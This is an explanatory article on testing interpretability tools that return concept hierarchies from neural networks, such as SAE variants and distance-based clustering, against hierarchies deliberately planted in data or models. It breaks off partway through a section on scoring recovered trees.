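# Testing tools that find concept hierarchies in neural networks against planted trees

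## Concept hierarchies and the problem of an unknown true tree

A concept hierarchy arranges concepts from general to specific, such as animal, dog and poodle. Neural networks seem to learn such hierarchies in training, although nobody programs them in. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside a network, have built tools that take a trained network and return a hierarchy of its concepts. It is hard to tell whether the network actually has that hierarchy, because there is usually no known hierarchy to compare it with. Evolutionary biologists have the same problem with the tree of life, since nobody watched the species branch off from one another, so they test their tree-building methods on cases where they know the true tree. Interpretability researchers can do the same by building a hierarchy, called a planted tree, into the data or the model. The hierarchy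 that a tool then returns is called the recovered tree.

### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Pythia-160M, a small open model common in this research, the list has 768 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in 768-dimensional space.

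Single entries of the list rarely mean anything on their own. Most of the tools rest instead on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept has its own direction in the space and that an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each d is the direction for one concept, and each z is that concept's strength in the input. Nearly all the z values are zero. A feature is a concept as the network represents it, and is usually taken to be one of these directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. Its sum would contain directions for tennis, each of the two players, England, a decisive victory, and so on.

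A model benefits from representing far more features than it has dimensions. It can do this through superposition, which gives features directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. A 768-dimensional space has only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but many more that come close, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark made of artificial activations, fits 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. The cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour then averages about 0.15, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. This overlap causes interference, because measuring an activation along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that points partly the same way.

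A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It works in two steps:

f = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that, in the simplest case, sets negative values to zero. The entries of f are the latents, and a latent fires when its entry is above zero. Each latent owns one column of D, which is its direction, so the second line rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, just as the hypothesis would have it. Training minimises

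‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes activating many latents at once. In the standard version, S is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of f, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Some such constraint is essential because without it, x can be written as a sum in endless ways, and there is no reason for any of them to match concepts.

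Even with the constraint, a latent might not match a feature. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs that differ only in their random starting point end up with different latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no SAE design that performed perfectly on their artificial activations, which they built so that the linear hypothesis holds.

The loss also has no term for any order among concepts. A plain SAE may contain a latent for poodles and a latent for dogs, but it outputs a flat list that doesn't link the two. Tools that return hierarchies have to add the links, either by building a tree into the SAE's training or by working out afterwards which latents fire together.

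### Two kinds of hierarchy

Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, distinguish taxonomic hierarchies, which relate classes to subclasses, from compositional ones, which relate wholes to their parts. A poodle is a kind of dog, while a verb is part of a sentence. Inheritance helps tell the two apart, because whatever is true of all dogs is true of poodles, but a verb need not share any properties with the sentence that contains it. Activations should also reflect the difference, since a dog feature should be active whenever a poodle feature is, but a wheel feature can be active without a car feature. The trees discussed from here on are taxonomic. Brill and Carlson say that taxonomic hierarchies have received less attention as a model for synthetic data than compositional ones, which researchers commonly generate from formal grammars.

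In practice, some links in these hierarchies don't mean "is a". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) counts a tennis racket as a child of tennis, although a racket is not a kind of tennis, because its criterion is only that the specific concept typically implies the general one. Tools that link features by their firing patterns stray further from "is a". *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) links SAE latents across the layers of two Pythia models when the tokens that activate one latent largely cover those that activate another. In 99.6% of the links among the most persistent latents, the two latents' contexts overlapped, but the tokens of one were not strictly a subset of the other's. A diagram of such links can look like a taxonomy even though most of its lines don't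 mean "is a".

### The parts of a tree

A tree with eight leaves is enough to introduce the vocabulary:

```
living thing
├── animal
│   ├── dog:     A poodle,  B beagle
│   └── cat:     C Siamese, D Persian
└── plant
    ├── conifer: E pine,    F spruce
    └── flower:  G rose,    H tulip
```

The leaves, A to H, are the end points of the tree. In biology they are species, and here they are the most specific concepts. Every node above them is an internal node, and the topmost node is the root. A clade is the set of all leaves below one internal node, so the node "dog" gives the clade AB. The tree has six informative clades: AB, CD, EF, GH, ABCD and EFGH. The full set of eight leaves is uninformative because it is a clade of every tree on these leaves.

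Cutting a branch divides the leaves into two sets, and this division is called a split. A cut above "dog" separates AB from the other six leaves. Cuts above "animal" and "plant" both separate ABCD from EFGH, so the six clades yield only five different splits.

Splits are the natural unit for unrooted trees, which many methods in biology return. An unrooted tree shows which leaves group together but not where the top is. The example, once unrooted, has 13 branches, and the root could sit on any of them. If it sits on the branch that leads to A, the first division separates the poodle from the other seven leaves and the next separates the beagle from the remaining six, even though the splits are unchanged. This would be a serious problem for a concept hierarchy, because the root determines which concepts are more general.

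A node with more than two children is a polytomy. If a tool cannot tell the dogs from the cats, the nodes "dog" and "cat" disappear and "animal" has the four children A, B, C and D. A polytomy can also be correct. The hundreds of dog breeds need not divide in two at every step, and each parent in the trees of *SynthSAEBench* has four children. A reader cannot tell from the tree alone whether a polytomy reflects the facts or a lack of evidence.

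Branches can also have lengths. In biology, the length represents time or the amount of genetic change; for concepts, it would usually be some distance between activations. The tree without its lengths is called the topology, and even a small tree can have many possible topologies. Eight leaves allow 10,395 unrooted topologies when every branching is two-way, and *PhyloVAE* (2025), a method for learning from collections of evolutionary trees, uses all of them in one experiment. Each can be rooted in 13 places, which gives 135,135 rooted trees.

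The vocabulary borrowed from biology obscures a difference between the internal nodes of species trees and those of concept hierarchies. In a species tree, the internal nodes are extinct ancestors, and biologists normally have data only from the leaves. In a concept hierarchy, an internal node such as "dog" is itself a concept and may have its own feature and latent. A tool can therefore group poodles with beagles correctly but still put the wrong latent above them.

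### Why a plausible tree proves little

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model or how they are ordered, but people can look at a recovered tree and ask whether it makes sense. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) draws a tree of the animal classes in the last layer of an image network and reports that it matches a phylogenetic tree "to an astonishing degree". *Tree SAE* (2026) introduces an SAE with a built-in tree and illustrates the result with parent latents whose children cover narrower cases, such as company names. Grandien and colleagues found that evaluation across the field relied heavily on illustrations like these, with no agreed requirements for a good hierarchy.

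Such pictures are weak evidence, because a clustering algorithm will return a tree for any table of distances, even random numbers, and authors tend to print the branches that came out well. A deeper problem with using the human taxonomy as the standard is that the network may organize its concepts differently from people. A mismatch could therefore be a mistake by the tool or reflect how the network actually organizes its concepts.

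Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, built trees of 38 Indo-European languages from the activations of language models and compared them with a tree that linguists had estimated from vocabulary. The models' trees recovered the broad groups well. In the tree from the multilingual model XLM-Roberta, for instance, the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages are distinct from one another. But XLM-Roberta and two other models pair Greek with Welsh, which share little vocabulary. The clustering may have made a mistake, or these models may represent Greek and Welsh alike for some reason unrelated to descent. Script is clearly one influence of that sort, since Slavic languages written in Cyrillic cluster apart from those written in Latin letters. The linguists' tree is a reasonable reference, but it cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody put that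 tree into the models.

The same doubt applies to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which compares an SAE with a human concept system and concludes that the SAE reorganises the human hierarchy rather than copying it. The share of parent-child pairs that were no longer nested rose from 12% to 63% as the child concept became smaller and more latents fired at once. The number of latents that fire at once is a setting of the SAE, which suggests that at least part of the reorganisation comes from the tool. A comparison with human categories cannot show how much of it was already in the network.

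Biologists deal with this problem in three ways. First, they simulate the evolution of DNA sequences along a tree they chose and check whether the method being tested recovers that tree. Second, they test the method on real sequences with a known history, such as those from viruses bred in a laboratory that recorded every division of the stock. Third, they prove that a method is consistent, meaning that its probability of returning the true tree approaches one as the data grow without limit, provided that the assumptions about how the data arose are correct.

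*Algorithmically Aligned Neural Agglomerative Tree Construction* (2026) tests tree-building methods on 128 simulated data sets for each combination of tree size and sequence length, each with a known true tree. The true trees are unknown for its more than 26,000 sets of real sequences, so the study uses the best trees found by an earlier project as references, which may themselves be wrong.

All three checks have counterparts for neural networks. Experimenters can generate artificial activations from a tree they choose, train a network on data whose hierarchy they wrote, or prove theorems about what a tool will do with unlimited data.

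### Family trees of whole models

A neighbouring line of research also applies evolutionary methods to language models, but the leaves of its trees are whole models, and the trees show which model descends from which. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, treat a prompt as a gene and the token a model continues it with as the variant of that gene. Models that often continue the same prompts in the same way count as close relatives. From these similarities they drew family trees covering 111 open and 45 closed models. They could check the method against the known history of five models of the Mistral family, whose development is public, and it returned the correct topology. This is a modest test, because five leaves allow only 15 unrooted binary topologies. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, built a similar tree for 305 models from the meaning of their answers.

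In these trees, each descendant model started from its parent's weights. The concept of a poodle does not descend from the concept of a dog in that sense, so recovering the ancestry of models from their answers is not evidence about the order of concepts inside any of them.

### What exists and what is missing

The parts of a full test for concept trees already exist. *SynthSAEBench* contains 128 planted trees that cover 10,880 of its features, but its scores assess features one at a time (whether a latent has the right direction and fires on the right inputs) and don't measure the shape of the trees. Peng and colleagues tested SAEs on three hierarchies with known levels (prefixes, geography and biological species). The larger SAEs, with roughly 65,000 or 131,000 latents, had the best recovery at every level. That is encouraging, but counting the concepts and parent-child pairs that an SAE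 recovers tests less than comparing whole trees would.

*H-Probes* (2026) instead uses probes, which are simple functions that researchers fit to activations using the right answers. On questions about leaves and common ancestors, the probes' estimates of depth in the tree correlated with the truth at 0.91. But depth alone does not determine a tree, and their estimates of the distance between two nodes correlated with the truth at only 0.37.

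Researchers can also plant a taxonomy in a real language model. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities with nonsense names, arranged them in a tree of the same shape as the example above, and further trained existing models on sentences about the entities' properties. The sentences never named a category. Clustering the activations after this training recovered the planted tree exactly for OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly for Pythia-160M, while clustering the same models' activations before the training failed to recover it.

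This is the closest thing the field has to a recorded lineage, but the setup made the tree easier to recover. The experimenters supplied the eight entities, so the clustering did not have to discover any concepts. It also merges all groups in pairs at every round, so it can return only perfectly balanced trees, which make up 315 of the 135,135 possible rooted binary trees for eight entities. The match is shown for a single run, as two diagrams to compare by eye, with no tree distance.

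There are many measures for comparing trees. The best known is the Robinson-Foulds distance, which counts the splits found in only one of two trees. *Morphology-Aware Multimodal Representation Learning for Insect Phylogenetic Reconstruction* (2026) applies it to a tree built from an image network's activations, but the aim is to learn about insects, and the reference is an evolutionary tree rather than one planted in the network. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) scores the folder hierarchies that AI agents make from scattered records by the clades they share with a reference, which tests the agents' work rather than their inner concepts.

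Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) come closest to putting the parts together in *When Trees Are Not Enough*. They generated activations from 24 planted features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two, and ran several tools on them. Their own tool returned the correct set of parents for all 24. A plain SAE found all 24 features and reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but it does not produce parent links. HSAE allows each feature only one parent, so its errors on the two-parent features should not count against it. But it also placed only two of the eight single-parent features correctly, despite finding 23 of the 24 features. A tool can therefore find the features and still get the hierarchy wrong, which is the strongest reason to score the hierarchy separately. The study used artificial activations and a graph instead of a tree, and it counted correct parent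 sets, whereas a biologist would measure a distance between trees.

No study among preprints up to early December 2026 appears to plant a hierarchy in a trained network, have an interpretability tool return a complete concept tree, and score that tree against the planted one with a tree distance. The full test is still a proposal, and the evidence for it comes from experiments on its separate parts and from its long use in biology.

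## How current tools produce a hierarchy

A tool must return a tree to be tested against a planted tree, but many current tools return less than that. Some tools link the latents of an SAE, while others use no latents and cluster the activations of concepts that the experimenter has already named.

### Searching a trained SAE for pairs

Activation coverage measures how nearly a general latent fires whenever a more specific one does. For a candidate parent p and a candidate child c,

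coverage(p, c) = (number of tokens on which p and c both fire) / (number of tokens on which c fires)

and p counts as a parent of c if the result exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose the poodle latent fires on 200 tokens, the dog latent on 2,000, and both together on 190. The dog latent then covers 190/200 = 0.95 of the poodle latent's firings, while the poodle latent covers only 190/2,000 = 0.095 of the dog latent's. With τ at 0.9, the poodle goes under the dog and not the other way round.

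The field has no standard value for τ. *Tree SAE* (Cao and colleagues) gives the formula without a number. Grandien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 for SAEs of image models, and they weight each firing of the child by its strength, so weak firings count little. Peng and colleagues exclude weak firings by counting a candidate parent or child as active only when its activation exceeds 0.05, rather than zero.

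The raw list of pairs includes shortcuts that skip a level. If the poodle latent qualifies as a child of the dog latent, and the dog latent as a child of the animal latent, the poodle latent will usually also qualify as a child of the animal latent. Both teams delete these shortcuts. Grandien and colleagues also discard small isolated groups, latents that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, and latents whose children make up 5% or more of the SAE's latents.

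Even after this cleaning, the result is usually not a tree, because the coverage formula allows a latent to have several parents. For a plain SAE trained on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, Grandien and colleagues obtained graphs averaging 2,120 latents and 3,011 links. A forest (a set of separate trees) with 2,120 latents has at most 2,119 links, so roughly 900 of the links must give a latent an additional parent. The food and music hierarchies that Peng and colleagues print look much neater. Each has 33 latents and 32 links, as a tree of that size would, but they selected these latents by hand from a larger graph.

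Masked cosine similarity is a related measure that compares how strongly two latents fire, not just whether they do. Its original version takes the tokens on which latent A fires and computes the cosine between the two latents' activations on those tokens. It then does the same for the tokens on which latent B fires and keeps the larger of the two values. The result is the same whichever latent comes first, so it cannot show which one is the parent. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, made it directional by using only the tokens on which the candidate child fires:

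similarity(p, c) = Σ aₚa꜀ / (√Σaₚ² · √Σa꜀²)

Here aₚ and a꜀ are the activations of parent and child, and each sum runs over the child's tokens. The method multiplies the result by the child's highest activation divided by the parent's, and accepts a link if the product is above 0.6.

Masked cosine similarity is closely related to coverage. If every firing counts as 1 and every silence as 0, it equals the square root of coverage, so the two measures rank candidate parents in the same order. A similarity threshold of 0.6 would then correspond to coverage of 0.36, far looser than the 0.9 used by Grandien and colleagues, although scaling and the varying strengths of real activations change the exact figure. Cao and colleagues tried four versions of masked cosine similarity on their own SAEs. The version with binary activations and no scaling found the best pairs, and the version with graded activations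 and scaling, which Bussmann and colleagues had used, found the worst.

Bussmann and colleagues used their measure to draw trees across SAEs of different sizes. They trained SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents on a small model of children's stories. They started from a latent in a small SAE, looked for its children in the next larger SAE, and then looked for those children's children in the one after that. If a latent had several parents, they kept only the most similar one. The levels of the resulting tree are the SAE sizes they chose to train, so a concept's depth depends partly on that choice. They offer the trees as a way to explore groups of latents and warn against reading them as a complete picture of the model.

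### Where coverage goes wrong

Two failures in *Tree SAE* show that nested firings need not reflect related concepts. One involves a dense latent, meaning one that fires very often, in this case on 20% of the test tokens. Its direction lay close to the main axis along which the model's activations vary, and the researchers could find no meaning in the tokens on which it fired. Yet it had perfect coverage of most of the interpretable latents that fire less often, so the formula made it the parent of almost everything. Chance alone would give coverage of about 0.2, so the overlap is systematic, but the latent has no concept that its supposed children could be cases of. Grandien and colleagues remove latents with too many children in order to exclude this kind of parent.

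The other failure is harder to filter out. Under the coverage rule, a latent for expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays, had three children. Two fired on narrower cases of time, but the third fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fired only weakly on those political words, but the formula treats any value above zero as a full firing. Weighting by the child's strength would not help, because the weak firing is the parent's. A stricter threshold for the parent, like the one Peng and colleagues use, would remove the link if the parent's value fell below it.

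Such cases occur in more than one design. Cao and colleagues found an unrelated pair with coverage of about 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE. In the layer-spanning graphs of Stecher and colleagues, one latent fired on words that open and frame a sentence, such as "Although" and "Despite". Of the latents below it that had descendants, only three were specialisations, and the rest were there because their contexts happened to overlap.

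A strange link can also accurately reflect the model. Grandien and colleagues show a CLIP latent for "pool" with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables below it. Billiard tables look nothing like swimming pools, but CLIP learned from captions, which use the word "pool" for both, so the confusion is probably in CLIP itself.

### Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs

Coverage works only if the parent's latent fires when the child's does, and ordinary SAE training discourages this. Activating both a dog latent and a poodle latent uses two of the few latents allowed per token. The SAE can use just one if the poodle latent also carries the dog direction and the dog latent stays off. This is called absorption, and several SAE designs are meant to prevent it.

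The Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, named after the nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several SAEs inside one another. In the main experiment, on the language model Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the others. So do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

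loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + a small term that keeps latents from falling silent

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. A latent in the first block lowers the error in all five terms, and there are few places in that block, so training favours concepts that help on many inputs. A dog latent there also has a reason to keep firing on poodles. If it stopped, the smallest SAE would reconstruct poodles badly, because the poodle latent further down the list is not available to it.

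With 40 latents active per token, the Matryoshka SAE explains slightly less of the variance in the activations than a comparable flat SAE (70% against 72%) and takes about 50% longer to train. Its output is still a list of latents, divided into five blocks. A latent's position shows which block it belongs to but not which latent in an earlier block is its parent, so researchers have to add the links with coverage or masked cosine similarity. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the training doesn't guarantee that the same latents will reappear in another run or at another level of sparsity. A hierarchy from a single run might therefore be partly specific to that run.

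Grandien and colleagues compared this design with a variant that nests the number of active latents instead of the size of the SAE. The variant has to reconstruct each image from its 64 strongest latents, then its 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144. On CLIP, it was the only one of the six designs they tested that produced a hierarchy with substantially more than two levels. It had over 1,100 latents at the third level or below, compared with about 80 for the plain SAE and two for the SAE with nested sizes. The choice of what to nest can therefore determine whether a deep hierarchy appears, even when the underlying network is the same.

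A matching pursuit SAE, which Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changes how the SAE selects latents. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents from the activation in one pass. Matching pursuit works through them one at a time:

1. Take the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the latent whose direction best matches the remainder, and set its strength by projecting the remainder onto that direction.
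3. Subtract that latent's contribution and go back to step 2 with what is left, until the set number of steps is complete.

If an activation consists of 3 units of "dog" and 1 unit of "poodle", and the two directions are at right angles, the procedure picks "dog", subtracts it, and then picks "poodle". After each subtraction, the remainder is at right angles to the latent just picked. This suits a geometry the paper calls conditional orthogonality, in which concepts on different levels of a hierarchy have directions at right angles, while the directions of siblings may overlap. The paper reports that the design preserves this geometry on artificial hierarchies where other SAEs distort it.

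The order of picks is not a hierarchy, because it depends on the strengths in each input and the SAE stores no parent links. With 1 unit of "dog" and 3 of "poodle", the same procedure would pick "poodle" first. Searching for links afterwards also works badly. When Grandien and colleagues applied their coverage procedure to a matching pursuit SAE trained on CLIP, the graph was empty, probably because subtracting one latent makes others with similar directions unlikely to be picked next. Masked cosine similarity produced a graph, but its parents were no more general than its children. The same SAE had the best reconstruction of the six, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for the plain SAE. Good reconstruction is therefore little evidence that a hierarchy can be recovered from the latents.

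### Sub-dictionaries that open with their parent

The designs discussed so far leave the links to a later search. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, made them part of the SAE. Their hierarchical SAE starts from a proposal about geometry, that the direction for "corgi" is the sum of the direction for "dog" and a second direction that sets corgis apart from other dogs. These second directions need only a small subspace for each general concept. The SAE accordingly has a top level of general latents, and each of them has its own small SAE for its special cases:

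x̂ = Σⱼ [ zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ · SAEⱼ(Vⱼx) ]

The sum runs over the k top-level latents that respond most strongly, where zⱼ is a latent's strength and dⱼ its direction. The matrix Vⱼ projects the activation into the small subspace, SAEⱼ selects a single sub-latent there, and Uⱼ projects the result back. Each small SAE runs only when its top-level latent is active, so a child cannot fire without its parent, and the sub-latents add very little computation. The loss includes an extra term, with a weight of 0.1, for the error of the top level on its own. Without it, the top-level latents might only turn the small SAEs on and off and have no meaning themselves.

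The output is a forest of two-level trees in which every parent has the same number of children, 16 or 64 in the experiments on Gemma 2 2B. Muchane and colleagues show coherent examples, such as a latent for marriage with sub-latents for divorce, engagement and marriage. They conclude that the SAE learns a semantic hierarchy. However, the links are not strictly taxonomic, since divorce is not a kind of marriage.

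On image data, Grandien and colleagues got a much less favourable result. They trained the design with 361 parents of 16 children each and compared how specific parents and children were, counting a latent as specific if it fires on images that resemble one another. The child was more specific than its parent in almost none of the links, whereas random assignment would give half. The children fired with their parents, as the design requires, but they were not special cases of them. The two studies' results may differ because one used text and the other images, or because selected examples can look coherent in an SAE whose average link is poor.

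The design also always returns two levels and the same number of children, whatever the network contains. Because each small SAE keeps one sub-latent whenever its parent fires, a sentence that mentions a dog without naming the breed will still activate some child of "dog".

### Tree SAE

Tree SAE, the design of Cao and colleagues, drops the fixed number of children and allows more levels. It arranges its latents in layers and stores, for every latent, the index of its parent, which can be any latent in an earlier layer or an imaginary root above them all. (These layers belong to the SAE and are separate from the layers of the language model.) Before the SAE uses a latent's activation f, it applies a gate:

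f*(x) = f(x), if the parent is the root or the parent's own f*(x) is above zero

f*(x) = 0, otherwise

The rule applies from the top of the tree down, so when a latent is inactive, every latent below it is inactive too. This guarantees perfect coverage for every stored link, so coverage is no longer evidence that the link is right.

To rule out pairs like the time latent and the political parties, Cao and colleagues add what they call the reconstruction condition. A parent should not merely fire alongside its child but also help to rebuild the child's concept. If d\* is the true direction of that concept, and dₚ and d꜀ are the directions of parent and child, the score is

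S = min(d\* · d꜀, d\* · dₚ)

with all directions scaled to length 1. The score is high only if both latents point partly towards the concept. The political latent scores much lower with the time latent than the two genuine children do, and the dense latent scores low with the ten supposed children that the authors checked.

Alignment is not enough on its own either. For a latent that fires on "Monday", one of the latents best aligned with the true direction fires on fragments such as "Mon" and "Poly", apparently as numerical prefixes. It is better aligned than the time latent, so alignment alone would put Monday under number prefixes. Coverage is the only evidence for putting it under time.

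Tree SAE does not compute the score during training, as d\* is unknown. It relies on a layered loss, which resembles the Matryoshka loss:

loss = Σₗ ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ)‖²

plus a term against silent latents. Here x̂ₗ is the contribution of layer l, so the first layer has to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two layers together, and so on. A short calculation by the authors shows why this should bring the parent into line. Take an input that consists only of the child's concept. Let Sₚ and S꜀ be the cosines of the parent's and the child's directions with d\*, and assume that the two directions are at right angles to each other, which was nearly true in the trained SAEs. With the best possible strengths, the losses are

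ordinary loss = 1 − Sₚ² − S꜀²

layered loss = 2 − 2Sₚ² − S꜀²

The ordinary loss can fall to zero with Sₚ = 0 and S꜀ = 1, where the parent is unrelated to the child's concept. The layered loss is 1 in that case, because the first layer reconstructs nothing. But the layered loss is lowest at Sₚ = 1 and S꜀ = 0, where the parent has taken over the child's concept. The paper's proposition allows for this outcome. The risk is greatest for a parent with only one child, because a parent with several dissimilar children cannot match all of them at once.

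Tree SAE also has to choose which parent to store for each child. If it puts a child under a parent that rarely fires, the child never fires either and learns nothing. Every several thousand training steps, it therefore reassigns dead children, those that haven't fired for more than 10 million tokens. It gives each possible parent a capacity C, the total training loss on the inputs where that parent fires. It then assigns the children one by one, each time to the parent for which C divided by the number of children it would then have is largest. With capacities of 12, 6 and 3 and four children to place, the parents get three, one and none. Halfway through training, any children that are still dead move to the root, where no gate can stop them from firing. In a four-layer SAE, this procedure reduced the share of dead latents to almost zero, while 8% of the third layer stayed dead without it.

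This keeps latents in use, but it complicates scoring the tree, because each parent's target number of children depends on where the reconstruction error is and may not match the number of subclasses the network distinguishes. A child that fires also keeps the same parent permanently. To some extent, the SAE sets the branches first and then learns concepts to fit them.

### How Cao and colleagues tested the links

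Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs with two and four layers on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and compared them with plain, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs. All had 24,576 latents and took their input from layer 5 of the model. From each SAE, they drew 100 parents from the half of the latents that fire more often. They collected each parent's children using masked cosine similarity and, for Tree SAEs, also the stored links.

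To judge a pair, they needed the true direction of the child's concept. As a substitute, they trained a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and used the probe's direction. A pair passed if the parent and child were both among the five SAE latents whose directions correlated best with the probe.

A much larger share of pairs passed in Tree SAE than in the other designs at every level of sparsity. Within Tree SAE, the stored links did slightly better than pairs from masked cosine similarity. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, so the children of one parent seem to cover different cases. The paper also reports that some stored links still fail the condition and that the rigid structure leaves Tree SAE with more dead latents than other designs.

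The test is strict about alignment, since two particular latents out of 24,576 will almost never both land in the top five by chance. But the probe direction is only a proxy for the truth, because it comes from the child latent's own firings. If that latent fires on an incoherent set of tokens, the probe direction will be incoherent too. The comparison also favours Tree SAE somewhat, because the layered loss is designed to produce this kind of alignment. Most importantly, the test only looks at sampled pairs, so it can show that "company name" belongs under a broader latent, but not that a child is missing, that two branches should be one, or that the whole tree matches the order of concepts in GPT-2.

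Other new designs store links too. One, by Luo and colleagues (2026), trains several SAEs together with the relations between them, according to Grandien and colleagues.

### Clustering concepts that already have names

The remaining methods start from a list of concepts instead of a list of latents. The experimenter chooses the concepts, runs texts or images about each one through the network, and usually averages the activations to get one vector per concept. An algorithm then builds a tree from a table of the distances between these vectors. Sobotka and colleagues used a method of this kind to recover their planted taxonomy of invented entities.

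Agglomerative clustering is the most common choice. It merges the two closest concepts into a cluster, computes the distance from that cluster to everything else, and repeats until a single cluster is left. In average linkage, the distance between two clusters is the mean of all distances between their members. The last merge becomes the root. The method assumes that all leaves are equally far from the root, and it can build the wrong tree when they are not.

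Neighbour joining, which biologists have used since 1987, does without this assumption. A small example with the dogs and cats of the earlier tree shows the difference. The distances are invented, and they come from a tree in which poodle pairs with beagle and Siamese with Persian, but in which the beagle and the Persian sit on long branches:

| | Poodle | Beagle | Siamese | Persian | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
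| Poodle | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| Beagle | 5 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| Siamese | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| Persian | 6 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 20 |

The smallest distance is the 3 between poodle and Siamese, so agglomerative clustering merges a dog with a cat in its first step and cannot undo the mistake. Neighbour joining corrects each distance for how far the two concepts are from everything else. With n concepts, it computes

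Q(i, j) = (n − 2) · d(i, j) − sum(i) − sum(j)

and joins the pair with the lowest value. For poodle and beagle, Q = 2 × 5 − 14 − 20 = −24. For poodle and Siamese, Q = 2 × 3 − 14 − 14 = −22. Siamese and Persian also score −24, and the three remaining pairs score −22. The algorithm can therefore join the two dogs or the two cats, and both choices lead to the correct tree.

Suppose the algorithm joins the two dogs at a new node u. The branch from the poodle to u has length 5/2 + (14 − 20)/4 = 1, and the branch from the beagle has the remaining 4. The distance from u to the Siamese is (3 + 6 − 5)/2 = 2, and the distance from u to the Persian is (6 + 9 − 5)/2 = 5. The node u then replaces the two dogs in the table. With more concepts, the algorithm would repeat the procedure on the smaller table, but here only three entries are left and the tree is complete. If the distances add up exactly along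 the branches of some tree, as they do here, neighbour joining always finds that tree. It does not find the root, so a second step has to identify which end of the tree is the general one.

The correction can also mislead when the distances do not fit a tree exactly. In *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied neighbour joining to 81 languages in the translation model M2M-100. They had the model translate the same English sentences into each language and recorded how much attention it gave each English word. They defined the distance between two languages as how much one pattern of attention had to be reshaped to match the other. Most of the resulting tree agreed with the known language families, but it placed Yiddish near the Austronesian languages, even though Yiddish was closer to West Frisian (distance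 1.55) and Luxembourgish (1.61) than to any Austronesian language (at least 1.63).

Yiddish and those Austronesian languages are all unusually far from the rest, so their sums are large, and subtracting large sums pulls them together in the tree. This subtraction, which corrected the beagle's position in the example, misplaced Yiddish. Yet across all pairs, the distances along the tree's branches correlated with the original distances at 0.99. Because a tree can fit its table almost perfectly and still have a leaf in the wrong place, Zhao and colleagues recommend checking the tree against the distances themselves.

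In *MindCraft*, Tian, He and colleagues (2025) build what they call Concept Trees from changes across a model's layers. Their method is spectral, meaning it breaks a table of weights into its principal directions. They start with a sentence and a copy with one word changed, such as "powerful" to "powerless". In each layer, they take the last token's value vector, which is the information that attention can pass on from that token. They express this vector along the principal directions of the weights that produced it, multiply each component by its direction's importance, and keep the ten largest. Then they compute the cosine between the results for the two sentences. The first layer where the cosine falls below 0.9 is the branching layer for that pair of words.

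A Concept Tree starts with all concepts together at the root and splits them at their branching layers. In a medical example, diabetes and hypertension separate earlier than March and July do. Tian and colleagues take early branching as a sign that the distinction matters more to the model. Neither diabetes nor hypertension is more general than the other, so their relation differs from the one between dog and poodle. An early split also need not mark a broad distinction.

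The pairwise comparisons also may not fit any tree. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Suppose concepts A, B and C lie in the same plane, with B 20 degrees from A and C another 20 degrees beyond B. Then A and B count as unseparated, and so do B and C, but A and C count as separated because they are 40 degrees apart. No grouping of the three fits all of these results, so any tree must contradict at least one of them.

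### From output to score

Clustering has a practical advantage in a test against a planted tree because its leaves already have names. A latent has only a number, so someone has to decide which planted concept it stands for. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, show one way to do this. They adapted Muchane and colleagues' two-level SAE and trained it on the internal representations of an image classifier that had been trained to recognise only broad concepts. In artificial kitchen scenes, the SAE was meant to find ingredients, such as apples, and variants of them, such as red apples.

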